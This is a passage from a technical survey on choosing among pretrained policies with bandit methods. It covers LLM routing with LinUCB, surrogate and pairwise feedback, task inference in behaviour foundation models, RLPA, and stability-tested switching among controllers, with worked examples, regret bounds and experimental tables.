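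The method that rates only the model that answered uses LinUCB to choose models. After every T/m requests a model answers, the system collects a rating for one of that model's stored answers. It picks the answer whose rating would most increase the determinant of V_a, which favours requests unlike those already rated. In the worked example, the determinant of V_A is 25 × 3 = 75. Rating an answer to another coding question would raise it to 78, and rating an answer to another request for comfort would raise it to 100, so the system collects the rating for the comfort request.

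They also study a more expensive kind of feedback, in which a rated round reveals how every model would have scored on the request. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are

$$dT\sqrt{K/m}\ \ \text{(chosen model only)},\qquad \frac{dT}{\sqrt m}\ \ \text{(all models)}.$$

Estimation errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, and they affect all T requests, which gives the factor $T/\sqrt m$. When each rated round scores only one of the K models, each model gets about m/K ratings instead of m, and the bound grows by √K. Matching the bound for full feedback therefore takes K times as many rated rounds. With six models, 6,000 rounds that each rate one answer match 1,000 rounds that rate all six. Both plans collect 6,000 scores, but rating all six also requires calling models that the system would not otherwise have used.

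These bounds are not very informative at small budgets. One of the experiments has six models and 40 features. In that setting, even ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound falls below T, the largest possible regret, only when m exceeds d²K = 9,600. The table gives the measured regret over 60,000 requests.

| Rated rounds | All models rated | Chosen model only, best stored answer | Chosen model only, latest answer |
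|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

With 20,000 single ratings, regret was still more than twice as high as with 1,000 fully rated rounds, a much larger difference than the factor of six in the theory. A likely reason is that a system with single ratings has to show users a weak model's answers to learn about that model, while full feedback gives the same information without this loss.

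Looking back through stored answers clearly helped when only the chosen model received a rating. With full feedback it made little difference, and at 1,000 rounds it did slightly worse than rating the latest request (673 against 632). The ratings in this experiment came from GPT-4's judgments in a public dataset. Wei, Pal and colleagues also used RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded scores for many models. Neither test used feedback from people.

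### Surrogate scores for models that did not run

A developer with benchmark logs could train a predictor to estimate how each model would have scored on a new request. This surrogate score takes almost no compute and fills in some of the missing feedback. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to use it.

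The first method, CABS-C, pools real and surrogate scores to train one model of the rewards. Predicted similarities between the language models determine which of them receive surrogate scores for a given request. If the system adds s surrogate scores each time, the regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dKT}{s+1}}+\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{T}{s+1}},$$

where ε limits the random error in a surrogate score. The first term is what a pool of K/(s+1) models would give, so with ten models and four surrogate scores per request, the system learns as if it had only two to compare. The second term is the price of the errors.

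In this formula, the error term stays smaller than the first term as long as ε is below $\sqrt{d/K}$. This is nearly always true when the embedding has more features than there are models, since the scores lie between 0 and 1. But the bound assumes that each model's surrogate scores have a constant bias plus noise that averages zero. CABS-C subtracts an estimate of the constant bias, which doesn't help when the bias depends on the request.

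A bias of this kind can undo the benefit of context, as policies A and B show. Suppose the predictor was trained on coding logs and gives A a score of 0.80 on every request. That score is correct for coding questions but 0.40 too high for requests for comfort, so the average bias is 0.20. Subtracting the average leaves 0.60 for both types. If B's surrogate scores are correct, the system now estimates that B is better on coding questions too (0.65 against 0.60) and sends every request to B. Real scores could correct this, but the system gets fewer of them for A once it stops running A.

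The second method, CABS-D, runs CABS-C alongside a separate learner that uses only real scores. It mixes their choices, giving more weight to the learner with the lower estimated loss. In theory, its regret is no worse than the better learner's, apart from the regret added by combining them. However, the published algorithm estimates CABS-C's losses partly from surrogate scores, so a predictor that overrates the models CABS-C chooses most often could delay the shift in weight to the other learner.

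The researchers tested both methods on benchmark data with no human feedback. The table shows average accuracy minus a cost penalty, at a medium cost weight, on two routing benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| CABS-C (pooled scores) | 0.531 | 0.602 |
| LinUCB | 0.544 | 0.656 |
| BaRP | 0.568 | 0.637 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.573 | 0.655 |
| CABS-D (separate learners) | 0.582 | 0.663 |
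| LinUCB with every model's real score | 0.602 | 0.707 |

Pooling surrogate scores with real ones, as CABS-C does, usually did worse than ignoring them, as plain LinUCB does. The linear version of CABS-C beat LinUCB in only one of six comparisons, which covered low, medium and high cost weights on the two benchmarks. CABS-D beat LinUCB in all six. At the medium cost weight, CABS-D closed about two thirds of the gap between LinUCB and full feedback on RouterBench, but only a seventh on SPROUT. The bound assumes that the errors in the surrogate scores don't vary with the request, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did.

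### Routing from pairs of answers

A router can also learn from comparisons. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* by Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), two models answer each request, and the router receives only the user's preference between the answers. Regret for a request is the best model's value minus the average value of the two models used. If the best model, B, has a value of 0.70 and C has a value of 0.50, pairing them gives a regret of 0.10, even if the user reads only B's answer. Regret is zero only when both models have the highest available value.

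The selection method is a form of Thompson sampling. It draws two sets of weights from the current posterior distribution and selects the model with the highest estimated score under each set. The weights apply to features that describe the request and the model together, so a comparison between two models can also inform the estimates for a third. LinUCB instead learns separate weights for each policy.

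This makes the choice of features very important. When Chiang and colleagues used general-purpose embeddings in a simulation based on exam questions, regret kept rising at almost the same rate, so the system was hardly learning. Regret levelled off after they adjusted the embedding on a small set of earlier queries and described each model by the categories of question it handled well. Their main tests used two benchmark datasets, so the results do not show how consistently real users would choose between the answers.

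### Choosing a controller at every step

A robot's situation changes many times a second, and different situations may suit different policies. HiP3, a method from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses LinUCB to choose among five control policies at every step of a simulated task. The features are the robot's current state, and the score is the reward the simulator returns for that step rather than human feedback.

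The policies come from the same logged data but differ in caution. Some pursue high predicted reward, and others stay close to situations where the learned model of the environment is reliable. The policy that runs also receives further training, so it changes over time, unlike the assistant's three policies.

The researchers compared LinUCB with a kernel version that can represent curved relationships between state and reward. The scores are averages on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

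| Task and source of the logged data | LinUCB | Kernel version |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 63.5 ± 2.2 | 62.0 ± 2.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed training data | 69.4 ± 3.6 | 63.5 ± 4.9 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 95.2 ± 5.5 | 86.8 ± 11.7 |
| Hopper, mixed training data | 100.1 ± 11.0 | 99.0 ± 2.8 |
| Average | 82.1 | 77.8 |

The spreads overlap on every task, so the results don't establish that the linear rule is better, but they also give no reason to prefer the more flexible one. A more flexible rule has more to learn from the same number of steps, which may cancel the benefit of its flexibility.

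LinUCB also learned only from the immediate reward, so it could not credit a policy for leaving the robot well placed for later steps. The system relied on the policies' continued training to handle long-term results. It had chosen the five candidates by running each of 100 policies for up to 500 steps in the new task, and the budget of 100,000 steps doesn't include these trials. When the researchers ranked the candidates from logged data instead, the average score was 78.4.

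### Modiste and help for individual people

Modiste is a rare case in which a contextual bandit learned online from real people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide what help to show someone answering a question. The options include no help, a model's answer and a summary of other people's answers. The person always makes the final decision. The score depends on whether the person's answer matches the known correct label, not on a rating.

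The system starts with no information about a new user and estimates how often that user will be wrong with each kind of help on each kind of question. One version uses LinUCB, and the other averages the user's errors on the most similar past questions. Both add an allowance for uncertainty, so they try every kind of help on every user, including help that may cause that user to make mistakes.

The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to a version of Modiste or to a fixed rule.

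| | Animal pictures | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 50 |
| People per condition | 5 | 10 |
| Decisions per person | 100 | 60 |
| Kinds of help | None, classifier, consensus of other people | None, language model |
| Fixed rules compared | Each kind of help for every picture, and one policy for all users | Each kind of help for every question, and one policy for all users |

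The picture task suited personalization because the researchers had corrupted some of the images so that the classifier was reliable on deer and cats and the consensus was reliable on horses and frogs. In the last ten trials, both versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed rule. The version based on similar questions did significantly better than every alternative (p < 0.001), but each average rests on only 50 answers, ten from each of the five people in a condition.

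The exam questions covered mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, and the language model was good at all of them except mathematics. Both versions of Modiste did better than giving no help (p < 0.01), but neither did better on average than always showing the model's answer. Most participants benefited from the model in almost every subject, which left little to personalize. In many cases, Modiste still learned to withhold the model's answer on mathematics questions, especially from people who were good at them.

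The LinUCB version was weaker in simulations based on the behaviour of 20 other participants. For simulated users who needed different help with different pictures, its error rate was 0.19 above the best possible, compared with 0.08 for the version based on similar questions and 0.15 for one policy learned from the whole group. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the weaker result to LinUCB's linear assumption. A policy that suits most people can also do better than a personal one learned from only 100 decisions.

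Modiste also had an unusually clear signal, because the researchers knew the right answers and could score each decision immediately. Participants learned after every trial whether they and the help had been right, so they could adjust how much they trusted each source during the session. This is useful for them, but it changes the error rates that the system is estimating.

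## Searching a continuous family of policies

The methods so far choose from a list of policies that the developer trained one by one. A behaviour foundation model replaces the list with a single network that takes the robot's current situation and a vector z of perhaps 50 numbers, and returns an action. Each value of z gives a different policy, so the pool is continuous and no system could try every policy in it. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains such a model to control a humanoid, using a single space of z for both following a given movement and maximizing a reward.

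Developers train these networks on movement data without task rewards. Searching for a good policy is manageable because z is a list of weights that describes its policy's objective.

### Why a policy's return is a dot product

The network describes each situation s by d numbers, its features φ(s). Whereas LinUCB's features describe a request before the system answers it, these describe the situations that a robot reaches as it moves. The model covers every reward that is linear in the features,

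$$r(s)=w^{\top}\varphi(s),$$

where the weights w set how much the task rewards each feature. During pretraining, the system draws many vectors z and trains the policy π_z to earn as much as it can of the reward $z^\top\varphi(s)$.

The network also learns how much of each feature a policy will collect. These totals are the policy's successor features,

$$\psi(s_0,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0,\pi_z\Big],$$

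where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Because w stays the same throughout the run, it can come out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t w^{\top}\varphi(s_t)\Big]=w^{\top}\psi(s_0,z).$$

Multiplying two short lists of numbers therefore predicts the return of any policy in the family under any linear reward, without running the policy. If the developer knew w, she could get the best policy for the task by setting z to w.

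Developers usually find w by computing the reward for tens of thousands of recorded situations and fitting the weights by regression. This is easy in a simulator, where a formula gives the reward, but not if a person has to judge each situation. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) propose OpTI-BFM, which learns w from the rewards a robot receives while it acts.

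### Choosing z optimistically

At every step, OpTI-BFM does the following.

1. It fits the weights by ridge regression with penalty λ, as LinUCB does, using the rewards received so far and the features of the situations visited. This gives an estimate ŵ and a matrix V that records those situations.
2. It forms a confidence set around ŵ.
3. It picks the z with the highest return that any weights in the set would allow, which is

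$$\psi(s,z)^{\top}\hat w+\beta\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^{\top}V^{-1}\psi(s,z)}.$$

4. It runs π_z for one step, receives a reward and updates ŵ and V.

The index has the same form as LinUCB's, but LinUCB uses one set of features for both the regression and the bonus. OpTI-BFM fits the weights to the situations visited, so an episode of 1,000 steps provides 1,000 data points for the regression instead of one. It computes the bonus from the successor features of policies it may never have run.

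Finding the best z exactly would mean searching a 50-dimensional space at every step. Pretraining makes the policy with z = w roughly the best one for weights w, so the promising values of z lie among the plausible weights. OpTI-BFM draws 128 candidates from a confidence set of twice the usual radius, computes the index of each and runs the best. The search region shrinks as the confidence set does. A step takes 3.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.8 for running a fixed policy.

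A Thompson sampling variant needs no search. It treats the weights as normally distributed around ŵ with covariance V⁻¹, draws one vector from that distribution, and runs the policy with that vector as z.

### An example with two features

Suppose a robot's network has two features. One is 1 when the robot is moving fast and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 when its body is upright and 0 otherwise. The table includes three policies from the family. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that each policy's successor features are the same from every situation and that λ and β are both 1.

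In its first nine steps, the robot moves fast without being upright and gets a reward of 0.5 each time. The diagonal entries of V are then 10 and 1, and the estimated weights are 0.45 for speed and 0 for being upright.

| Policy | Successor features (fast, upright) | Index after 9 steps | After 5 more steps with reward 0.5 | After 5 more steps with reward 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 9, 2 | 7.53 | 6.53 | 7.65 |
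| Walk | 7, 7 | 10.49 | 6.33 | 9.29 |
| Stand | 1, 9 | 9.46 | 4.97 | 8.47 |

The system chooses walking, mainly because it has no evidence about the value of being upright. The robot is both fast and upright in each of the next five steps. If the reward stays at 0.5, being upright is apparently worth nothing, and the system switches to sprinting. If the reward rises to 1.0, the system keeps walking.

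In the first case the index for standing falls from 9.46 to 4.97, although the robot has never stood still. The kernel methods also learned about untried policies, but they needed an assumption about which policies are similar. Here the successor features link the policies, so the link is only as reliable as the network's predictions and the assumption that the reward is linear.

### What the regret bound covers

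Over n episodes, the regret of OpTI-BFM relative to the policy with the right z grows no faster than about

$$d\sqrt n,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof makes four assumptions.

- The network's successor features are exact, and each policy is optimal for its own z.
- The reward is linear in the features, apart from independent noise that averages zero.
- The system finds the z with the highest index exactly.
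- The weights and the features have limited size.

Trained networks satisfy the first assumption only roughly, and drawing 128 candidates does not satisfy the third. The bound also applies only to a version that keeps z fixed throughout each episode. In the experiments, the version that updates z at every step improved faster, but both eventually performed equally well.

If an episode can lose at most one unit of return, the total loss over n episodes is at most n. With 50 features, and ignoring constants, the $d\sqrt n$ bound is tighter than this only after 2,500 episodes. The evidence for the method's speed in practice therefore comes from experiments.

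### Results on simulated robots

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on three simulated bodies, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with four tasks each, such as standing, walking and running. They trained the underlying network with three random seeds, each time on 10 million recorded transitions without rewards. As a reference, they used the policy that ordinary regression selects from 50,000 labelled situations.

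OpTI-BFM reached the reference performance on all the tasks within 5 episodes, or 5,000 steps. The Thompson variant was clearly slower on Cheetah. The lower limit was a baseline that picked a random z at every step. The five episodes exclude tuning runs, which the researchers used to choose each method's settings separately for each body, according to total return. But OpTI-BFM needed little tuning, with only three values of β to compare.

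They also compared it with LoLA, a method from *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) for improving a policy that regression has already found. LoLA draws several values of z from a normal distribution centred on the current choice and runs the policy for each value from the same starting situation for a fixed number of steps. It then moves the centre towards the values that scored better. LoLA learns only from total scores and ignores the linear link between features and rewards.

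LoLA improved much more slowly than OpTI-BFM, but it was tested without two of its usual advantages, an informed starting z and the ability to reset the robot to earlier situations. Sikchi and colleagues had already found that LoLA learns more slowly without a good starting point. With both advantages, it improved on the regression policy by about 10 percent on simpler bodies and 40 percent on a humanoid within 20 episodes. The comparison therefore shows that the linear structure helps when a system starts with no information about the task, but not which method is better for refining a policy that already works.

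A maze task tested whether OpTI-BFM could find a reward that was zero almost everywhere. A four-legged robot received a reward of 1 per step only while it was in the goal cell. In the runs the paper illustrates, the robot explored the whole maze before it settled in that cell, and success came close to the reference within a few episodes.

In one further test, a single run of 30,000 steps, Walker's target speed stayed fixed at first and then gradually rose or fell. The standard method had trouble adjusting because it gave old rewards full weight. Discounting old rewards helped it follow the target more closely, but discounting them too quickly kept its estimates uncertain, and the robot could settle on poor behaviour. In another test, the system started with some labelled situations from the training data, and its initial performance rose quickly with their number. A developer with a small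 set of labels can therefore spare the robot some early trials.

### The labelling burden of a reward at every step

OpTI-BFM needs a reward after every step, so five episodes of 1,000 steps require 5,000 labels. This is a tenth of the 50,000 used for the reference, but far more than the single score per trial that a user would normally give. If a person takes two seconds to judge each step, labeling one task takes almost three hours.

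A person could instead rate whole episodes. The regression would then predict each rating from the total features collected in that episode. Each episode gives one equation for the 50 unknown weights, so determining them all would take about 50 varied episodes even without noise. The search may find a good policy sooner, since some weights hardly affect which policy is chosen. Rupf and colleagues prove that rewards for single steps determine the weights at least as precisely as episode totals, up to a constant factor, but they do not test learning from totals.

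They do test a version that decides when to ask for a label. It requests one only if

$$\ln\!\big(1+\varphi(s)^{\top}V^{-1}\varphi(s)\big)\ge\kappa,$$

that is, if the situation differs enough from those with labels. In the two-feature example with κ at 0.5, another fast step without an upright body would score 0.10 after the first nine, and the system would not ask. The first fast and upright step would score 0.74, so it would.

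On the easier tasks, this version performed as well as the original with less than a tenth of the labels, so a person might need to give a few hundred labels instead of 5,000. But with a higher κ, the robot needs more episodes to collect the same number of labels, and it may behave poorly in any of them.

A high threshold can also stop the learning too early, because the rule measures how new a situation is and not whether another label could change the choice of policy. Suppose being upright is worth nothing in the example, so that sprinting is the best of the three policies. After one label for a fast and upright step, the next such step scores 0.42, below the threshold. The index is then 8.40 for walking and 6.96 for sprinting, so the robot keeps walking, requests no more labels and never switches to sprinting. With κ at 0.1, it would collect the five labels it needs to switch.

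In these tests, the simulator computed the rewards used as labels. The researchers added random noise to the rewards, which slowed learning, and progress remained slow when the noise was ten times as large as the rewards. Human ratings also arrive late and, as the virtual-dog experiment showed, can depend on earlier behaviour. No fixed set of weights on the current situation can represent such ratings, and their errors aren't independent noise.

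People may find it easier to compare recorded clips. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) take pairs of short movement clips, each pair labeled with the better clip, and look for the z that best matches the features of the preferred clips. A program with access to the true rewards made most of the comparisons. With its labels, cutting the pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 percent on the Quadruped tasks.

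They also used existing sets of human comparisons for two robot-arm tasks. On one pen-handling set, their method scored 70, compared with 76 for the best alternative. On another, their method scored 89, compared with 75. In the button-pressing task, it succeeded 71 percent of the time, about the same as the best alternative's 70 percent.

All of those scores were measured after the network had been trained further. With the program's labels, choosing z alone gave an average return of 533 on the Walker tasks, while training the network as well gave 763. On tasks where a point had to move to a corner, the averages were 69 and 571. The results with human labels are therefore evidence for adapting the network to people's preferences, not for selecting among finished policies. The people had also labelled the clips beforehand, so nobody had to rate a robot while it tried out behaviours.

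### Behaviour outside the span of the features

The span of the features is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose the user in the two-feature example wants the robot to walk quietly. She gives 1 for a quiet step and 0 for a loud one, but the features have the same values for both. If half of the robot's fast and upright steps are quiet, the regression predicts 0.5 for all of them. No value of z represents a reward that favors quiet steps, and since pretraining never rewarded the difference, the family may not contain a policy that walks quietly.

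The regression may also attribute the user's wish to the wrong feature. If slow steps are usually quieter, it penalizes speed when she wants quiet, and the robot may stand still. Sikchi and colleagues note that if the reward is uncorrelated with every feature, regression reduces it to zero, which gives no guidance about what to do.

The guarantee fails too, because when the reward differs from the best linear fit, the regret bound from Rupf and colleagues gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Inaccurate successor features add a term that grows even faster. Regret compares the system with the policy that the best linear fit selects, so it leaves out any loss from behaviour that the family lacks.

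An experiment on Cheetah gradually increased the part of the reward that the features could not represent. On some tasks, OpTI-BFM's performance fell slightly more than the reference policy's. OpTI-BFM relies on the linear assumption both to estimate the weights and to decide which situations to visit, whereas the reference used data collected independently. The ordinary benchmark rewards are not exactly linear either, and these small violations did not prevent good results.

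Poor performance does not always mean that the family lacks a good policy. Sikchi and colleagues found better policies than the regression had chosen simply by searching over z with the true reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain one way in which regression picks the wrong z. It minimizes the average squared error, and if nearly all situations have low rewards, those dominate the fit. The few situations that matter most may then get low predicted rewards. They show that the loss in return is at most

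$$\lVert\Delta M\rVert_1\,\lVert\Delta r\rVert_\infty,$$

where Δr is the error in the reconstructed reward and ΔM is the difference between how often the chosen policy and the optimal one visit each situation. A policy can be optimal despite a badly reconstructed reward if it still goes to the right places.

The BLS method starts from the regression weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward situations. A penalty keeps the new predictions close to the old ones. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over five ways of learning the features, success rose from 28.7 percent with the regression policy to 35.1 percent with BLS. LoLA reached 27.7 percent after 20 episodes with reward labels.

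Adding features did not solve the problem. In a maze task with one type of feature, regression's success rate fell from 74.3 percent with 50 features to 9.2 percent with 500, while that of BLS fell from 87.7 to 79.6 percent. The larger regressions had to estimate many more weights from the same number of labelled situations.

A better choice of z is enough if the family contains a good policy. Otherwise, the developer has to train the network further or add a policy from elsewhere. To tell which case applies, she could ask several people to rate the same recorded moments. Errors that differ from person to person are probably noise. If people agree and the fitted reward still doesn't match their ratings, the features leave out something they care about.

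## Trials that change the state of the system

Most of the robots in the experiments so far return to a starting position before each episode. A robot at work can't do this, and neither can a user in the middle of a conversation. If one controller tips the robot over, the next one starts with the robot on its back, just as policy B starts with an annoyed user if policy C has annoyed them. The next score then reflects both the policy that ran and the state it started in, where the state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next.

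Suppose a drone has to hover at a target and can use three controllers. At every step, Fast halves the distance to the target, Slow reduces it by 10 percent, and Bad doubles it. Fast takes over after Bad has left the drone 100 metres from the target, while Slow starts 1 metre away. Over three steps, the distances are 100, 50 and 25 metres for Fast and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 metres for Slow. The averages are about 58 and 0.9 metres, so a system that compares them ranks Slow far above Fast.

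Regret also becomes ambiguous. Once the drone is 100 metres away, Fast is the best possible choice, so running it gives zero regret measured from that point. But if Fast had run from the beginning, the drone would never have been there. Policy regret compares what happened with what would have happened if a single policy had run throughout, and the regret bounds below use the same comparison.

### How long RLPA runs each policy

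RLPA (reinforcement learning with policy advice) handles the states that each policy inherits from the previous one by switching policies less and less often. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) introduced it for a system that has m pretrained policies, receives a reward between 0 and 1 after every step and never resets.

The effect of a bad start depends on the policy's span H, the largest difference that the starting situation can make to its total reward. Suppose a policy needs 20 steps to get a fallen robot back on its feet and earns 1 per step after that. Starting on the floor lowers its total reward by 20 however long it runs, so H is 20. If the policy has run for n steps in K separate runs, bad starts can distort its average reward by at most HK/n. For 1,000 steps in 1,000 runs, this limit is 20, which is useless for rewards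 between 0 and 1. For 1,000 steps in 10 runs it is 0.2, and for 100,000 steps in 17 runs it is 0.003.

RLPA keeps K small in the following way.

1. It gives each policy an index, where μ̂ is the average reward so far, t the current step, δ a small error probability and Ĥ a guess at the best policy's span:

$$\hat\mu+(\hat H+1)\sqrt{\frac{48\ln(2t/\delta)}{n}}+\hat H\,\frac{K}{n}.$$

2. It runs the policy with the highest index for at most as many steps as that policy has already run, so each full run doubles the policy's total.
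3. It stops the run early and rejects the policy if the policy's overall average falls too far. The limit is the allowance for uncertainty before the run plus the allowance now.
4. It works in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and every new stage brings back all the rejected policies.

(The paper calls the stages trials and the runs episodes.)

The rejection rule deals with policies that do well for a while and then get stuck. Such a policy may have a much larger span than Ĥ, so its allowance is too small to be valid, and its good early record could keep it in use for a long time. Because RLPA cuts these runs short, its regret bound depends on the span of the best policy and not on the spans of the others. RLPA may also reject the best policy while Ĥ is too small, so it brings rejected policies back at each stage and increases Ĥ with the stage length.

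If Ĥ grows as the logarithm of the stage length, RLPA's regret against the best input policy is of order

$$\sqrt{mT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. If there is a clear gap between the best policy and the others, Azar and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with log T.

The √(mT) guarantee takes a long time to become useful. It applies only once Ĥ reaches the true span H, which takes about e^H steps, or 22,000 for a span of 10 and 485 million for a span of 20. The constants are also large, so with four policies and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound drops below T, roughly the largest possible regret, only after about 50 million steps.

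### Why the number of states drops out, and what recovery requires

General reinforcement learning methods have to learn what each action does in each state. The regret bound for UCRL2, one such method, grows with S√(AT) for S states and A actions. RLPA learns only the average reward of each of the m policies in its pool, so neither S nor A enters its bound. With 64 states and 4 actions, S√A is 128, while √m is 2 for a pool of four policies. The size of the system can still matter indirectly, because recovering from a bad start may take longer in a larger system.

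Azar and colleagues tested this on simulated grids where the four corners paid different rewards and two of the four directions of movement usually failed. RLPA received four policies, one of which was optimal. Over 100,000 steps, its regret per step hardly changed as the grid grew, while UCRL2's rose to about its maximum. A version of UCRL2 that received four complete models of the grid, including the right one, beat RLPA on small grids but soon lost its lead on larger ones. If the pool has no good policy, RLPA keeps losing the same amount at every step, and UCRL2 will eventually overtake it.

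All of this assumes that the best policy in the pool eventually returns to the same set of recurring states from any state it inherits, so that its long-run average reward is the same from every start, and that its span is finite. A poor policy can then waste time and leave the robot on the floor, but the best policy can always recover, losing no more than H in total reward. The other policies don't have to meet these conditions. But if one of them can break the robot's leg, the assumption fails, because no policy in the pool can recover from that.

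RLPA also learns about only one policy at a time. Azar and colleagues suggest crediting a reward to every policy that would have taken the same action, but this would break each policy's record into many short pieces. K could then be nearly as large as n, and the error from bad starts would no longer shrink.

### Minimum running times

Switching between policies can be unsafe even if each policy is safe on its own. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y. One controller turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2x). Either controller brings the state to zero if it runs for two steps in a row. But if the system alternates between them at every step, the state can grow without limit, going from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8).

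Control engineers prevent this with a dwell time, a minimum number of steps before the next switch. The length depends on how quickly each controller reduces the state it inherits. A common requirement is that, after t steps,

$$\lVert x_t\rVert\le\kappa\rho^t\lVert x_0\rVert+\beta w_{\max},$$

where ‖x‖ is the size of the state, or its distance from the target. The factor κ allows for an initial rise, ρ is the factor by which the inherited part shrinks at each step, and the last term covers disturbances of size up to w_max, such as gusts of wind. Control theorists call this exponential input-to-state stability. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, prove that the state stays bounded if all controllers meet this condition and each one runs for more than

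$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

steps. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, that means at least 11 steps. After that time, the inherited part is smaller than it was at the switch, so the initial rises can't build on one another.

### Pools with controllers that destabilise the system

RLPA's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bad step can cost only so much. In control problems, the cost often grows with the distance from the target, and some controllers in the pool may drive that distance up without limit. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* by Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023) shows what Exp3, the bandit rule for arbitrary scores, does with such a pool. Their example has a single number as its state:

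$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.01\,u_t+w_t,$$

where w_t is a random disturbance between −0.3 and 0.7. Each controller sets u_t = Kx_t for some fixed K, so apart from the disturbance, it multiplies the state by 1 + 0.01K at every step. Fast corresponds to K = −50, Slow to K = −10 and Bad to K = 100.

| Method | Pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3, with a new choice at every step | Most controllers stabilise the system | The state does not settle |
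| Exp3 in batches of several steps | Most controllers lack the required stability | The state grows exponentially |
| Exp3 in batches of several steps | Only a few controllers destabilise the system | The state shows large spikes |

The drone's controllers help explain these failures. Suppose the pool has two copies of Slow and one of Bad. If each runs equally often, the state grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 every three steps, even though two of the three controllers are stable. Exp3 is slow to correct this because a step's score depends on the state at the start of that step. When Bad doubles the distance, the increase appears in the score of whichever controller runs next.

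In a batch, one controller runs long enough for some of its own effects to appear. With batches of ten steps, Bad takes the drone from 1 metre to 1,024 metres, and the distance at the start of each step averages 102 metres. If Slow runs next, it brings the drone closer at every step, but its average is 667 metres because it started at 1,024. Exp3 therefore rates Slow below Bad. When many controllers are bad, the state may never become small enough to reveal which ones are good.

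When only a few controllers are bad, the good ones usually keep the state small. A bad controller then starts close to the target, and its cost over a batch may not be high enough to rule it out. Exp3 tries it again from time to time, and each trial can cause another spike.

### Exp3-ISS and its stability test

Li and colleagues propose Exp3-ISS, which can remove a bad controller without relying on the scores to identify it. The algorithm runs Exp3 in batches and checks the stability condition after every step, with the state at the start of the batch as x_0. If the state exceeds the limit, the algorithm permanently removes the controller, ends the batch and draws another from those that remain.

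Slow meets the condition with κ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and βw_max = 7. If Bad starts at 1 metre and the disturbances happen to be zero, the test proceeds as follows.

| Steps since the start of the batch | Largest distance allowed | Distance under Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.81 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.73 | 8 (removed) |

If Bad starts at 100 metres instead, the limit after one step is 97 and the distance is 200, so the system removes it at once. A controller that meets the condition never fails the test, so the system never removes a good one. A destabilising controller may pass, but only while it keeps the state within the limit.

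Li and colleagues assume that the developer knows κ, ρ and β in advance and that at least one controller in the pool meets the condition. If these values are too strict, the test can remove every controller, in which case Li and colleagues suggest loosening the values and starting again. The system must also observe the complete state, but it needs no model of how the state changes and can treat the controllers as black boxes.

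Here too, full batches must last at least ln(2√2 κ)/ln(1/ρ) steps. For Slow's values the minimum is 10 steps, after which the inherited part of the state is at most 35 percent of its original size.

### The exponential cost of bad controllers

For N controllers, of which M fail the stability condition, the policy regret of Exp3-ISS is at most of order

$$N^{1/3}T^{2/3}+e^{O(M)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound needs one more condition, that the best stable controller gradually forgets its starting state, so that two runs from different positions end up close together.

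The N^{1/3}T^{2/3} term comes from running in batches. Longer batches make the scores more accurate but allow fewer choices, and the best length is about (T/N)^{1/3}, which is 50 steps for eight controllers and a million steps. The term grows faster than the √T of ordinary bandits, but no method can do better on the general bandit problem in which past choices affect present losses. Li and colleagues expect the same to hold for switching control, but they don't prove it.

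Regret can be much lower when the learner has more information about the system. Nakamura and colleagues obtain regret of order √(T log N) when the learner is given the dynamics and, after each step, the whole cost function. It can then compute the cost every controller would have incurred under the same disturbances, so it no longer depends on bandit feedback. For 81 controllers and a million steps, √(T log N) is about 2,100, compared with 43,000 for N^{1/3}T^{2/3}. Their result also requires every controller to be stable, which a developer who knows the dynamics can check beforehand.

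The exponential term exists because running a black-box controller is the only way to tell that it is bad. If each bad controller doubles the state before the system removes it, ten in a row multiply the state by 1,024, and a cost equal to the square of the distance rises by a factor of about a million. The term doesn't grow with T, so its contribution to the average cost per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, but the drone could still hit the ground during the run.

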